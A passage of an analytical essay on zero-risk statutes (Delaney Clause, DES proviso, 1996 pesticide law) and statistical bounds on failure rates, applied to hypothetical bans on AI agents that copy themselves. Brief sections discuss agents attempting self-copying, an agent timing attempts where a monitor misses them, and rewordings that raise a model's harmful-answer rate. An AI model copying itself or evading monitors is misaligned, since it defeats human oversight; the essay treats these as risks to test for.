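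The FDA found that the tumours arose through a hormonal mechanism specific to rats, and that studies in female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs had not shown the effect. It estimated the highest human intake at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. In male rats, a daily dose of 35.8 milligrams per kilogram had no adverse effect on the relevant hormones. The order gives the safety margin as 210-fold, but these two figures imply about 143. The agency concluded that Red No. 3 met the ordinary standard of a reasonable certainty of no harm, but revoked the approval "as a matter of law". The FDA (2025) said publicly that claims of a risk to people "are not supported by the available scientific information".

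In *Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit declined to decide whether the clause would apply to Red No. 3 if the dye caused tumours only indirectly, through its effect on the thyroid. In its order, the FDA decided that the mechanism made no difference and that negative results in other animals could not outweigh the positive rat studies. It also refused to convene an advisory committee because it saw no genuine scientific dispute that the dye caused cancer in male rats.

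Micro-Tracers, a company that uses the dye to check whether medicated animal feed is evenly mixed, later asked for an exemption or a safe tolerance for that use. According to The Daily Intake's *FDA Denies Request for Public Hearing on Repeal of Authorizations*, the FDA refused because the revocation was a legal decision that did not depend on the safety of any specific use. The ban takes effect on January 15, 2027 for food and January 18, 2028 for ingested drugs.

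### A test for AI statutes

These cases concern food, workplaces and air pollution, so any test for an AI statute is inferred from them, and it applies only to US federal law. They suggest checking whether the statute sets a fixed consequence that follows automatically from a finding. The table applies this test to several wordings of the self-copying rule.

| Wording | May the regulator accept a tiny risk? | Closest precedent |
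|---|---|---|
| "No agent may be released unless it is safe." | Yes, and it may have to | Benzene case |
| "The agency shall set limits that provide an ample margin of safety." | Yes | D.C. Circuit on the Clean Air Act |
| "Developers shall prevent agents from copying themselves", with nothing about exceptions | Possibly, if it proves that enforcement would gain almost nothing | *Alabama Power*, *Ober* |
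| "An agent found able to copy itself shall be deemed unsafe and shall not be released." | No, once it has made the finding | *Young*, *Les* |
| The same ban, where one component has the ability but the whole agent, when tested, does not | Possibly | *Scott* |

The original self-copying statute, which bars any agent that can copy itself from the market, falls between the third and fourth rows. Its language is absolute, but no finding triggers the ban. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is in a similar position. A court would probably look at the rest of the law. If other sections required the regulator to weigh the size of other risks, or if legislators had considered a numerical threshold and rejected it, the regulator would probably lose, as the FDA did. The regulator would have a better chance if the law aimed to prevent serious harm and neither its text nor its history ruled out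 exceptions.

Reinterpreting the key word is unlikely to work. A regulator who argued that an agent is not "able" to copy itself if it does so only once in a billion tasks would repeat the FDA's argument about "induce". *Monsanto* is more likely to help where a literal reading would cover almost every system, as with a ban on language models that are able to produce a certain text. A court might reject that reading as absurd, just as Leventhal refused to treat a single molecule as a food additive, but this would not entitle the regulator to exempt a model that produced the text at a low but measurable rate.

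Where the doctrine is available, a low failure probability per task does not show that the gain from enforcement is trivial. The FDA's one in a million was the risk to one person over a lifetime, but a limit of one in a million per task would allow the self-copying agent to break the law every day. The regulator would have to consider the total number of failures and how much harm each could do.

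A developer might also argue that AI is much more useful than lipstick dye, so Congress is less likely to have intended an absolute ban. The D.C. Circuit gave this kind of argument some weight when it suggested that legislators would not have considered losing much of the American diet trivial. But the Ninth Circuit later enforced almost identical statutory language against pesticides that farmers were using on food crops. Usefulness would probably matter only if the text were ambiguous.

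Under the strictest wording, the regulator's remaining discretion is in making the finding, so it must settle any doubts about the evidence before announcing it. The EPA listed the pesticide phosmet as a carcinogen but was still re-evaluating it four years later, when it lost *Les*.

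## Replacing zero with a detection limit or a stated risk level

When a statute allows no de minimis exception, lawmakers can still redefine zero or replace it with another standard. Congress did both with the Delaney Clause. In 1962 it let farmers give animals carcinogenic drugs if an approved test found no residue in the meat, milk or eggs. In 1996 it took pesticide residues out of the clause and put them under a general safety standard, which regulators read as a lifetime cancer risk of at most one in a million.

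### The animal-drug proviso

Lawyers call the 1962 change the DES proviso, after diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that farmers used to fatten cattle. DES caused cancer, but it left an animal's body quickly, so the meat might contain no detectable trace if the farmer stopped the drug early enough before slaughter. The proviso exempts a feed additive from the clause if the FDA finds that the additive will not harm the animals and that methods the agency has "prescribed or approved" will detect "no residue" in food from those animals.

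The legal question was now whether an approved test had found a carcinogen, not whether someone had used one. *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law from within the Justice Department, recounts the debate in Congress. Abraham Ribicoff, the cabinet secretary then responsible for the FDA, promised that the clause's basic principle would "remain unimpaired". Representative Leonor Sullivan doubted this and warned that new tests too often reveal carcinogenic residues when "the damage is done". The government had once spent $10 million removing hormone-treated chickens from the market after learning that their skin contained such a residue. The House rejected her amendment to delete the proviso.

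Sullivan was right about the chemistry, because every test has a detection limit, an amount below which it cannot find the substance. Cooper (1985), in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, reduced the problem to the question "How hard do you have to look?" Cooper, a former FDA chief counsel, thought Congress had assumed that chemists could confirm that a substance was completely absent, which they never can. If the FDA had demanded such proof, nobody could have used the proviso, but accepting any test at all would have let a manufacturer comply by using a bad one.

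### Where one in a million came from

The FDA decided to base the required sensitivity on cancer risk. Its proposal in the Federal Register (1973) began with feeding a drug to laboratory animals at several doses and counting tumours. Statisticians would then extend the relationship between dose and cancer down to a dose at which the risk was tiny, and convert that dose to a concentration in food based on how much of each food people ate. A manufacturer's test would have to detect the drug at that concentration.

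For the extrapolation, the FDA adapted a procedure that Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan had published in 1961. They assumed that each tenfold cut in dose lowers the cancer rate by one standard deviation on a bell curve. A rate of 1% lies 2.326 standard deviations below the middle of the curve, and a rate of one in a million lies 4.753 below. So if some dose gives cancer to 1% of the animals, dividing it by 10^2.427, or about 267, brings the estimated risk down to one in a million. Reaching one in 100 million means dividing by about 1,930. The FDA proposed to estimate the slope from each drug's data and, to be cautious, to use the lower end of its confidence interval, because a shallower slope means that risk falls more slowly as the dose falls.

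The 1973 notice gave one in 100 million only as an example of a suitable risk, and described the exposure the procedure would produce as "arbitrary but conservative". The FDA changed the figure to one in a million in a February 1977 rule. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, an unsigned set of notes that quotes the notices at length, gives the agency's later explanation. Many commenters had called one in 100 million unnecessarily conservative, and the commissioner agreed that it restricted useful products without much benefit to public health. The FDA wanted the level to be "as high as possible" without significantly increasing cancer risk, so that companies could use the drugs Congress had meant to allow. Outside suggestions ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 100 million. The agency found it hard to choose between one in a million and one in 10,000, and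 took the stricter level.

One in a million was therefore a policy choice between round numbers. How much residue it allowed also depended on the statistical model. Raising the permitted risk a hundredfold allows about seven times as much residue under Mantel and Bryan's original slope, but a hundred times as much if risk is proportional to dose.

The 1977 rule did not last, and the FDA published new proposals in 1979 and 1985 and a final rule in December 1987. In 1979 it also withdrew its approval of DES and revoked the official test for DES residues. But according to Cooper, the years of drafting had made the agency comfortable with risk estimates, and it began to use a risk level of one in a million elsewhere. In 1980 it allowed lead acetate, an animal carcinogen, in hair dye partly because the estimated risk was well below that level. It made the same argument for the two cosmetic dyes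 in *Young*, but the court rejected it.

### A detected residue is not zero

The 1987 rule set the sensitivity of the test and also defined "no residue" as any concentration below the one-in-a-million level. Meat could therefore legally have "no residue" of a drug even if the approved test detected the drug in it.

In 1995 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the FDA had no power to do this. The agency had wide discretion in choosing the test. It could reject a method too crude to detect the one-in-a-million level, and it did not have to switch to a better method whenever chemists invented one. But once an approved method found any residue, the Delaney Clause applied instead of the proviso. In a footnote, the Office conceded that the FDA could lawfully reach much the same result by approving a test sensitive down to the one-in-a-million level and no further.

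The FDA dropped its definition in December 2002, in *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"*. The one-in-a-million risk level now determines only how sensitive the test must be. Suppose the risk calculation gives a limit of ten parts per billion and the approved test can confirm as little as two. Meat with five parts per billion would have counted as having "no residue" under the 1987 rule, but would not under the current one. The FDA expected the change to cost very little, apart from perhaps a longer wait between an animal's last dose and its slaughter.

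According to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, a later amendment ties the target concentration in food to the risk to people instead of test animals. The FDA can therefore consider some drugs that cause cancer in animals but not in humans, although it had no such discretion with Red No. 3.

The DES proviso could serve as a model for the hypothetical self-copying statute. Congress could ban agents that are able to copy themselves, except where the agency finds that its approved tests will detect no copying. The agency could then use a risk level to decide whether three million tasks were enough and how hard the testers had to try to provoke copying. But if an agent copied itself even once during those tasks, the agency could not exempt it on the ground that one in three million was a low rate. If Congress wanted the tests to keep up with new methods, it would have to write that requirement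 into the statute, because the Office of Legal Counsel found no such requirement in the DES proviso.

### European feed and Listeria

The European Union based one of its zero limits on what laboratories could measure. EU law forbids genetically modified material that it has not authorised, but shipments of soya and maize often contain traces of it. In 2011 the European Commission adopted a limit of 0.1% by mass for animal feed, which officials called a "technical zero". The limit covers only crops that a country outside the EU has authorised and whose EU application is pending, or crops whose EU authorisation has expired. The Commission chose 0.1% because it was the lowest level at which the EU's reference laboratory validated its measurements.

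The Commission based its limit on what a test could reliably measure, whereas the FDA had first chosen a risk level and then required a test to match it. The 0.1% figure is easier to enforce because laboratories in different countries should agree on the result. But it doesn't show whether material is safe at that level, so the regulation also excludes material that the European Food Safety Authority has identified as potentially harmful there. An AI rule that set its limit at whatever current evaluations could reliably measure would likewise need a separate safety check.

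For Listeria, a bacterium that can kill vulnerable people, the number of samples matters as much as the sensitivity of the test. One EU standard for ready-to-eat foods in which Listeria can grow requires the producer to take five 25-gram samples from a batch and find no Listeria in any of them. American regulators also treat any detectable Listeria in ready-to-eat food as a violation and call this "zero tolerance".

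Five clean samples are weak evidence about a batch. If the samples are random and the test never misses contamination, up to 45% of the 25-gram units could still be contaminated, at 95% confidence. A batch with that much contamination would pass about one time in 20, and a batch with 10% of its units contaminated would pass 59% of the time. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take 299 clean samples.

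The same result supports a much stronger conclusion for a well-mixed food such as soup. Five samples add up to 125 grams, and if the bacteria are scattered evenly at random and the test can detect a single one, a clean result limits them to about one per 42 grams. We can't infer this for sliced meat, where one packet may be heavily contaminated and the next clean. Producers therefore rely mainly on hygiene and process controls, and use sampling as a check.

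AI failures are probably more like the sliced meat. An agent may behave well on almost every kind of task and badly on one, which a small sample can easily miss. A zero-tolerance statute that let the developer run only a handful of tests would permit a high failure rate.

### The Food Quality Protection Act

Congress instead chose a stated safety standard after the EPA lost *Les v. Reilly*. Carol Browner, the agency's new head, said that none of the pesticides threatened by the ruling posed an unreasonable risk and that the argument was about "the legal interpretation of the statute", according to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Review May Reignite Pesticide Debate*. Representative Henry Waxman, a Democrat who wanted tougher food-safety laws, objected that the Delaney Clause applied strict standards to "a really small slice" of the food supply, while a separate law let the EPA weigh the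 cancer risk from pesticides on raw crops against their benefits. He proposed a risk limit of one in a million for everything. Industry also wanted a negligible-risk standard.

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 changed the definition of "food additive" to exclude all pesticide residues, so the Delaney Clause no longer applied to them. The Act passed the House by 417 votes to none and the Senate by unanimous consent. Newspapers reported that it had repealed the clause, but Turner (1998), in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, pointed out that Congress had left the clause's wording unchanged. Another bill would have replaced zero risk with negligible risk for food additives, colours and animal feed as well, but it never came to a vote in committee.

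The EPA may now allow a pesticide residue on raw or processed food only if it is "safe". The statute, in *Requirement for tolerance or exemption*, defines "safe" as "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result from aggregate exposure". Aggregate exposure covers the whole diet and any other exposure for which there is reliable information. Turner also lists an additional tenfold safety margin for infants and children. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* describes an exception that lets the EPA allow slightly higher residues when a pesticide prevents a greater health risk or a significant disruption of the food supply.

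Turner places the one-in-a-million figure in "report language", the explanation that a congressional committee publishes with a bill, and it does not appear in the statute's definition of "safe". The report on this bill, the House Committee on Commerce's *Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* (1996), came out in July, about ten days before the bill became law. *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, an assessment by the environmental group EWG, says that regulators had long read "reasonable certainty of no harm" as one in a million and that the committee report reaffirmed this reading. The FDA had attached the number to the phrase over decades of applying it to food additives, and the EPA had used the same number, for 70 years of exposure, in its 1988 policy. The figure had become the accepted meaning of "safe", although the FDA first adopted it to decide how sensitive a chemical test should be.

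Where the number is written affects how binding it is. A court may treat a committee report as evidence of what Congress meant, but the report is not law. An EPA administrator who preferred one in 100,000 could argue that the statute's wording allows it, and opponents would cite the report. A drafter who wants a fixed limit should put it in the statute, but one who expects the science to change may prefer a regulation, which an agency can revise after public comment.

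The new standard was looser than the Delaney Clause for some residues in processed food and stricter than the old law for most other food. It also permits some deaths. If each of the roughly 265 million Americans in 1996 had faced a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer from a single pesticide, about 265 would have developed cancer from it, or fewer than four a year. Turner asked how many such cases the law would let regulators accept for each pesticide, and whether they could measure the combined effect of several pesticides.

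### Arguments for replacing zero

Critics of the Delaney Clause often pointed out that it grew stricter even though no one had voted to change it. *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (Merrill 1988) reports that in 1955 laboratories recorded a pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million as zero. It also cites a survey from the early 1980s in which FDA chemists found 60 chemicals in food, 39 of them at levels that the older methods would probably have missed. Toxicologists were also testing more substances and finding more carcinogens. Congress had expected the clause to cover a few dangerous additives, but by the 1980s it threatened to prohibit many substances present only in harmless trace amounts.

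The critics' argument only partly applies to AI. Better chemical tests find smaller amounts, which usually matter less, but better testing of an AI system may reveal a serious ability that earlier testers missed. A law that becomes stricter for that reason is working as intended. The argument applies better to a ban on a particular kind of output, because testers with enough computing power could eventually find an instance in almost any model.

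A literal zero-risk rule can also keep an older hazard in use by blocking a safer alternative. Cooper writes that when the FDA moved against the acrylonitrile drinks bottle, it could not consider that plastic bottles cause fewer injuries than glass ones. Merrill suspected that the FDA was more ready to find cancer in tests of a new additive than in tests of a familiar one. During the pesticide debate, Steve Russell of the National Agricultural Chemicals Association told the Los Angeles Times that farmers who lost the banned products might apply more pesticide.

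Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation made this argument about AI in *The Enemy of Good* in 2017. They compared allowing self-driving cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all of their scenarios the earlier release saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. A rule that allowed no fatal errors by the software would leave people driving themselves, which is more dangerous.

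The FDA's record also suggests that officials find ways around a rule they consider absurd. Merrill counted only four occasions when the agency relied on the clause to keep a substance out of food. Congress had tried to remove the agency's discretion, but the agency regained much of it by deciding what counted as an additive, an impurity or an appropriate test. A stated risk level at least lets the public see how much risk the agency accepts.

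### Arguments for keeping zero

Defenders of the clause doubted that anyone could calculate the risks reliably. The Cancer Letter reported that Arthur Upton, the director of the National Cancer Institute, said there was "no scientific way" to get precise estimates for humans from animal data, and that the country should not abandon the clause without equally effective safeguards. For the same data, the choice of model can change the limit by a factor of 37. To get from the dose that gives cancer to 1% of animals to a dose with a risk of one in a million, Mantel and Bryan's original method divides by 267, whereas a proportional model divides by 10,000.

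Officials under pressure may also keep asking for a risk estimate until they get one. Cooper says the FDA's food-safety centre wanted to ban a group of colour additives that included Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19. Its scientists said they could not assess the risk because they did not know which ingredients caused the cancer or how fast the skin absorbed them. Cooper found "overwhelming evidence" that the health secretary or her immediate staff overruled the centre. The FDA sent the question to other government scientists and used their estimates to approve the two dyes.

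Those estimates may have been sound. Merrill noted that even the FDA's critics had no plausible evidence against its exposure figures. A zero-risk rule doesn't remove the pressure either. According to a House report that Merrill cites, the Department of Justice insisted that the FDA's commissioner withdraw earlier statements that the two dyes caused cancer. Under a zero-risk rule, people who want a different result have to challenge the finding, which is usually harder to change than an estimate but can still change under pressure.

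Two writers who have spent much of their careers on environmental risk make a similar complaint about AI in the Breakthrough Journal. They want people to examine the assumptions behind "seemingly precise" claims about catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI were too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have no record of similar events and no accepted theory to calculate from. Upton thought unreliable estimates were a reason to keep a ban, but these writers think they are a reason not to impose sweeping restrictions. When estimates are unreliable, the outcome depends on whether the developer has to prove safety or the government has to prove danger.

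Defenders of zero also feared that once the law contained a number, people would bargain over it. The FDA's history supports them, since the agency relaxed its figure a hundredfold between 1973 and 1977 after commenters complained. Turner saw the clause as deciding who sets the limit as well as what it is, because it stopped regulators from trading cancer risk against other things. Food and Water, a Vermont campaign group that opposed the 1996 law, said "No Cancer" was a better rallying cry than "A Little Bit of Cancer". Even a strict number can be applied loosely. Watnick later found that the EPA was not strictly applying many of the 1996 law's protections for children, and asked whether its use of risk assessment was partly to blame.

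The remaining argument is that some mistakes are permanent. Nobody can undo a cancer, and Sullivan's chickens had reached the market before anyone found the residue. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wants development to stop, argued in Time magazine in 2023 that people would have to get superhuman AI right on the first critical try, because they would not survive for a second. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety, made a less drastic version of the argument in 2025, when he called for international "red lines" so that governments would prevent large and possibly irreversible harms instead of reacting to the first major incident.

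### When one failure could harm everyone

The food precedent depends on harms that occur separately. If eight billion people each run an independent one-in-a-million risk of death in a year, about 8,000 will die. That is a serious loss, but officials can predict it, count the deaths and withdraw the product if there are too many. If there is instead a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies together, each person's risk and the average number of deaths are the same. But almost certainly, nobody dies and officials have nothing to learn from, and if everyone does die, nobody is left to correct the mistake. A standard that limits only individual risk treats these two situations as equal.

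A detection limit also works differently for AI, because a failure too rare for testers to find still does its full harm when it happens, whereas an undetectable chemical residue usually does less harm than a larger one.

No realistic amount of testing could show that such a failure was rare enough. Suppose an agent carries out ten million tasks a day, and a regulator wants the chance of a catastrophe to stay below one in a million per year. The chance per task would have to be below about 2.7 in ten quadrillion. By the surgeons' rule of thumb, showing this would take around 11 quadrillion tests without a failure, or three million years of testing at the same rate. Testers also cannot run trials in which a failure would end the world, whereas the FDA could start from tumours it had observed at high doses.

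This weakens the case for replacing zero with a number, but writing zero into a rule does not make the risk zero. Developers may break the law, move to another country or fail to notice what a model can do. A fair comparison would weigh the risk remaining under a ban against the risk remaining under a numerical limit, but nobody can measure either one well. A ban does not require a regulator to believe an estimate that no test can support, but it gives up the benefits of the banned systems, which could include preventing other disasters.

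How much this matters depends on whether a single AI failure could harm everyone. The Breakthrough Journal essay doubts that it could. It expects the plausible catastrophes to resemble older risks, mostly from people misusing the technology, and notes that the best-known incidents so far occurred in tests designed to push models to their limits. If the essay is right, most AI harms are closer to car crashes or food poisoning, and a stated risk level is the better rule. But a legislature can reasonably want a stricter rule for the worst cases without being sure that the essay is wrong.

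A zero-risk rule for AI should require zero occurrences of something testers can safely observe, and the DES proviso is a better model for this than the 1996 Act. Testers can give an agent the chance to copy itself onto an isolated computer, where one success proves the ability without harming anyone. The statute could automatically bar release after one such success and let the agency decide how thorough the tests must be. It could also set a tolerable rate for failures that people can notice and repair, such as wrong answers or lost files.

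## Calculating a bound from test results

If a rule sets a tolerable failure rate, the developer has to show that its system's failure rate stays below that limit. The simplest evidence is a series of tests without a failure. A short calculation then gives an upper bound on the failure rate from the number of tests.

### The zero-failure bound

An agent that fails with probability p on each task has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n independent tests. This chance is nearly 1 when p is tiny, and it shrinks as p grows. The zero-failure bound is the value of p at which it has shrunk to α:

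(1 − p)^n = α

An agent with a higher failure probability would have had less than an α chance of a clean record. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − α^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/α) / n

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 95% confidence α is 0.05 and ln(20) is 2.996, so the bound is almost exactly 3/n. This is the surgeons' rule of thumb, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%.

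Under this formula, no finite number of tests gives a bound of zero, because α^(1/n) would have to equal 1. When α is below 1, α^(1/n) gets closer to 1 as n grows but never reaches it.

| Threshold | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | Failure-free tests for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 6.9 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 6.9 billion |

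Raising the confidence level requires far fewer extra tests than lowering the threshold. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence multiplies the number of tests by 2.3, while a threshold a thousand times lower requires a thousand times as many. At ten million tasks a day, the agent in the self-copying example would finish three million tests in about seven hours and three billion in 300 days.

Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side. If n tests produce no failures, the upper end of that interval is 3.7/n, compared with 3/n for a one-sided 95% bound. A regulator comparing two developers' figures should check that both used the same kind of interval.

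The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the three million tests consisted of 3,000 different tasks run 1,000 times each, and the agent either always or never failed on a given task. The results would then support a bound of only one in 1,000 on the share of tasks that cause failure. A language model's failure rate can depend almost this strongly on the task. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested a small Llama model on harmful requests that another model had reworded in 25 ways each. For one request, they estimated that the most effective rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%.

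A developer also needs a system much better than the threshold to be fairly sure of passing. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing three million tests without a failure. For a 95% chance of passing, its true failure rate has to be about 58 times lower than the threshold.

### What one failure does to the bound

Once the agent has failed a test, the zero-failure formula no longer applies. The standard replacement is the Clopper–Pearson method, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. Its upper bound is the failure probability at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer is α. For one failure in n tests, the equation is

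(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = α

The first term is the chance of no failures and the second is the chance of exactly one. At 95% confidence the solution is about 4.7/n.

| Failures | 95% upper bound after three million tests | Total tests needed for a bound of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 in a million | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 1.6 in a million | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 2.1 in a million | 6.3 million |
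| 10 | 5.7 in a million | 17.0 million |

A single failure therefore raises the bound by a little more than half. The new bound would not help the developer under a law modelled on the DES proviso, because one copy disqualifies the agent. If the law instead set a risk threshold of one in a million, the developer would have missed it but could still meet it with more testing.

The developer should decide on that extra testing in advance. Suppose it plans three million tests, sees one failure, and only then extends the run to 4.7 million. An agent with a failure rate of exactly one in a million could now pass either by having no failures in the first three million tests or by having one there and none in the extension. Its total probability of passing is about 7.6%, which exceeds the 5% limit for 95% confidence, so the developer can't claim that level. Extending the run again after a second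 failure would raise the probability further.

A plan that allows for failures from the start avoids this problem and is less likely to reject a good system. With 17 million tests and up to ten failures allowed, an agent has a 95% chance of passing if its true failure rate is about 2.7 times lower than the threshold, compared with 58 times lower when no failures are allowed. The regulator gets the same bound at the same confidence, but it must be willing to certify an agent that failed some of its tests.

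Clopper–Pearson also gives a lower bound, which shows how rough a measured rate can be. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model whose measured rate of harmful answers is one in 1,000, from 10,000 samples. The two-sided 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. (Their footnote puts the upper end at 1.8 in 10,000, which must be a slip, since it lies below the lower end.)

### Why Hoeffding's inequality needs so many more tests

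Some certification proposals use a different formula, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It applies to the average of any n independent results that lie between 0 and 1. The chance that the true average exceeds the observed one by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to α gives

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

For a margin of 0.001 at 95% confidence, n is about 1.5 million tests. If the agent passes all of them, the developer can conclude that its failure probability is at most one in 1,000. With the zero-failure formula, the developer can draw the same conclusion after the agent passes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

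The difference arises because Hoeffding's margin has to hold whatever the true failure rate is. When the true rate is 50%, the observed share of failures varies a great deal from one sample to the next, so estimating the true rate to within 0.001 takes a very large sample. The observed share varies much less when the true rate is near zero, but the simple Hoeffding formula doesn't take this into account. An agent that failed once in 1,000 tasks would fail about three times in 3,000, so 3,000 tasks without a failure are already good evidence against that rate.

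The gap widens as the threshold falls, because Hoeffding's formula squares the margin. A bound of one in a million requires 1.5 trillion tests under Hoeffding's formula and three million under the zero-failure formula. A developer with 1.5 million clean tests would report a bound of one in 1,000 using Hoeffding's formula, although the same tests support a bound of two in a million.

Hoeffding's formula is still useful when failures are common, or when each test produces a score instead of a pass or fail. Hoeffding's article also contains a sharper inequality, which reduces to (1 − p)^n when no test fails. A regulator who receives a simple Hoeffding bound for a record with no failures can therefore recalculate it with the sharper inequality and get a much lower number.

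### The limits of testing

A large developer could test a system on three billion short tasks but could not run it for three billion hours, and many safety standards count failures per hour. Engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft software, where the most critical functions were usually required to have a failure probability of about one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes about 342,000 years of running without a failure, or 342 years with a thousand copies running at once.

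Two papers made the argument in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini wrote one of them, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, in response to this requirement, as they recalled in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They argued that a requirement can be so strict that no one can demonstrate that a particular product meets it. They did not claim that software could never be that reliable.

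Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*, reached the same conclusion and extended it to fault-tolerant software, in which separately written programs back one another up. If one program fails once in 100,000 runs and its backup once in 10,000, each rate is easy to test, and both programs will fail together once in a billion runs if their failures are independent. They may not be independent, because inputs that are hard for one programmer to handle may be hard for another. Confirming by test that joint failures are that rare would take billions of joint runs.

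AI developers can make the same mistake when they use a monitor to catch an agent's failures. If an agent tries to copy itself once in 10,000 tasks and the monitor misses one attempt in 10,000, multiplying the rates gives one failure in 100 million tasks. This calculation assumes that the two rates are independent. If the agent tends to make its attempts in situations where the monitor often misses them, the true failure rate could be close to one in 10,000.

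According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but also recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### RoMA and gRoMA

Several research groups have tried to establish lower failure rates by using assumptions in place of missing test results. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose this as a way to certify AI systems under laws such as the EU AI Act. A regulator first publishes an acceptable failure probability and a range of small disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise, that the system must withstand. The developer then checks the system with two existing statistical tools that don't require access to the model's internals. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) examines one input at a time,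 and gRoMA extends it to a whole category of inputs.

For a single input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, RoMA has four steps:

1. Generate many randomly disturbed copies of the photograph, all within the permitted range.
2. Run each copy through the network and record the highest score that it gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), using the Anderson–Darling test. If they don't, rescale them with a Box–Cox transformation and check again.
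4. From the average and spread of the scores, calculate how much of the bell curve lies above the level at which a wrong answer counts as a failure.

The last step lets RoMA estimate failure rates too low to measure by counting failures. Suppose 1,000 copies of the photograph give wrong-answer scores that average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and a failure requires a score of 0.50. That threshold is five standard deviations above the average, and about one part in 3.5 million of a bell curve's area lies beyond it. The zero-failure formula would give a bound of three in 1,000 from the same copies.

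The extra precision comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve in a region where the test produced no data. Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has thicker tails. If the scores followed that distribution, with the same average and spread, the chance of a failure would be about one in 8,700, which is 400 times higher than under the bell curve. The Anderson–Darling test can reject a poor fit, but passing it doesn't prove that the curve fits the tail beyond the range of the sample.

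Levy and Perl support the method by citing a comparison with exact counts in *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025). An algorithm called Exact Count divides up the whole range of inputs and calculates the exact share that causes failures. It finished on six small synthetic networks, and RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact share on all six.

That is good accuracy for those networks, whose true failure rates ran from about 11% to 95%. But it is weak evidence of accuracy at rates of one in a million, where an error of one percentage point is ten thousand times the rate itself. RoMA also understated the failure rate on four of the six, including the two where its error was largest. In the 2025 experiments, Exact Count ran out of time after 24 hours on all five cases involving the ACAS Xu networks, which help aircraft avoid collisions, so nobody could check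 RoMA's answers there. Levy and Perl name these networks as an example of ones small enough for exact counting.

The normality assumption also fails fairly often. Levy and colleagues tested two versions of a small language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, replacing words with others of similar meaning. The scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors instead, the scores failed the normality test even after rescaling. RoMA still estimated the two failure rates at 5.6% and 6.1%, close to the 5.4% and 6.2% found by an exhaustive check. But these failures are also common enough that a tester could have counted them directly.

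Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee no longer holds when the scores are not normally distributed. They suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until the scores become normal, or checking every possible input where there are few enough. Narrowing the range is honest if the certificate lists the disturbances it excludes. But the developer would still be choosing the certified conditions partly because the statistics work there, and users will keep making typing errors even if the certificate excludes them.

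gRoMA adds another layer. The developer draws a random set of inputs from one category, runs RoMA on each one that the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far this average could be from the average for the whole category. Inputs that the network gets wrong before any disturbance drop out of the calculation, so the developer has to account for those failures separately.

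The Hoeffding step cancels most of the benefit of using the bell curve. With 3,000 photographs at 95% confidence, the margin is about 2.2%. Even if RoMA estimated a failure probability of one in a trillion for every photograph, the bound for the category would still be about 2.2%. Levy and Perl describe how their scheme would apply to an automatic braking system with a threshold of one failure in a billion hours. They note that a developer can calculate in advance the sample size required for 99% confidence, but they don't give the number. The simple Hoeffding formula gives about 2.3 quintillion photographs, each with its own set of disturbed copies. The developer would also have to convert failures per photograph into failures per hour.

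The braking example contains no measurements, and Levy and Perl describe a full trial on a real system as future work. They also warn that random disturbances could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. Their comparison with aviation is weaker than it looks. As they explain, the industry relies on traceable development and code inspection, rather than sampling, to establish its one-in-a-billion figure for software, and a neural network doesn't allow those methods.

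### Forecasting rare behaviour from common behaviour

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a test can reveal more than a pass or a fail. When a model refuses a dangerous request, there is usually still a small chance that it would have complied, which they call the request's elicitation probability. A thousand refused requests look identical in a pass-or-fail record, but their elicitation probabilities may range from one in a billion to one in ten. The highest ones give some indication of what a larger set of requests would contain.

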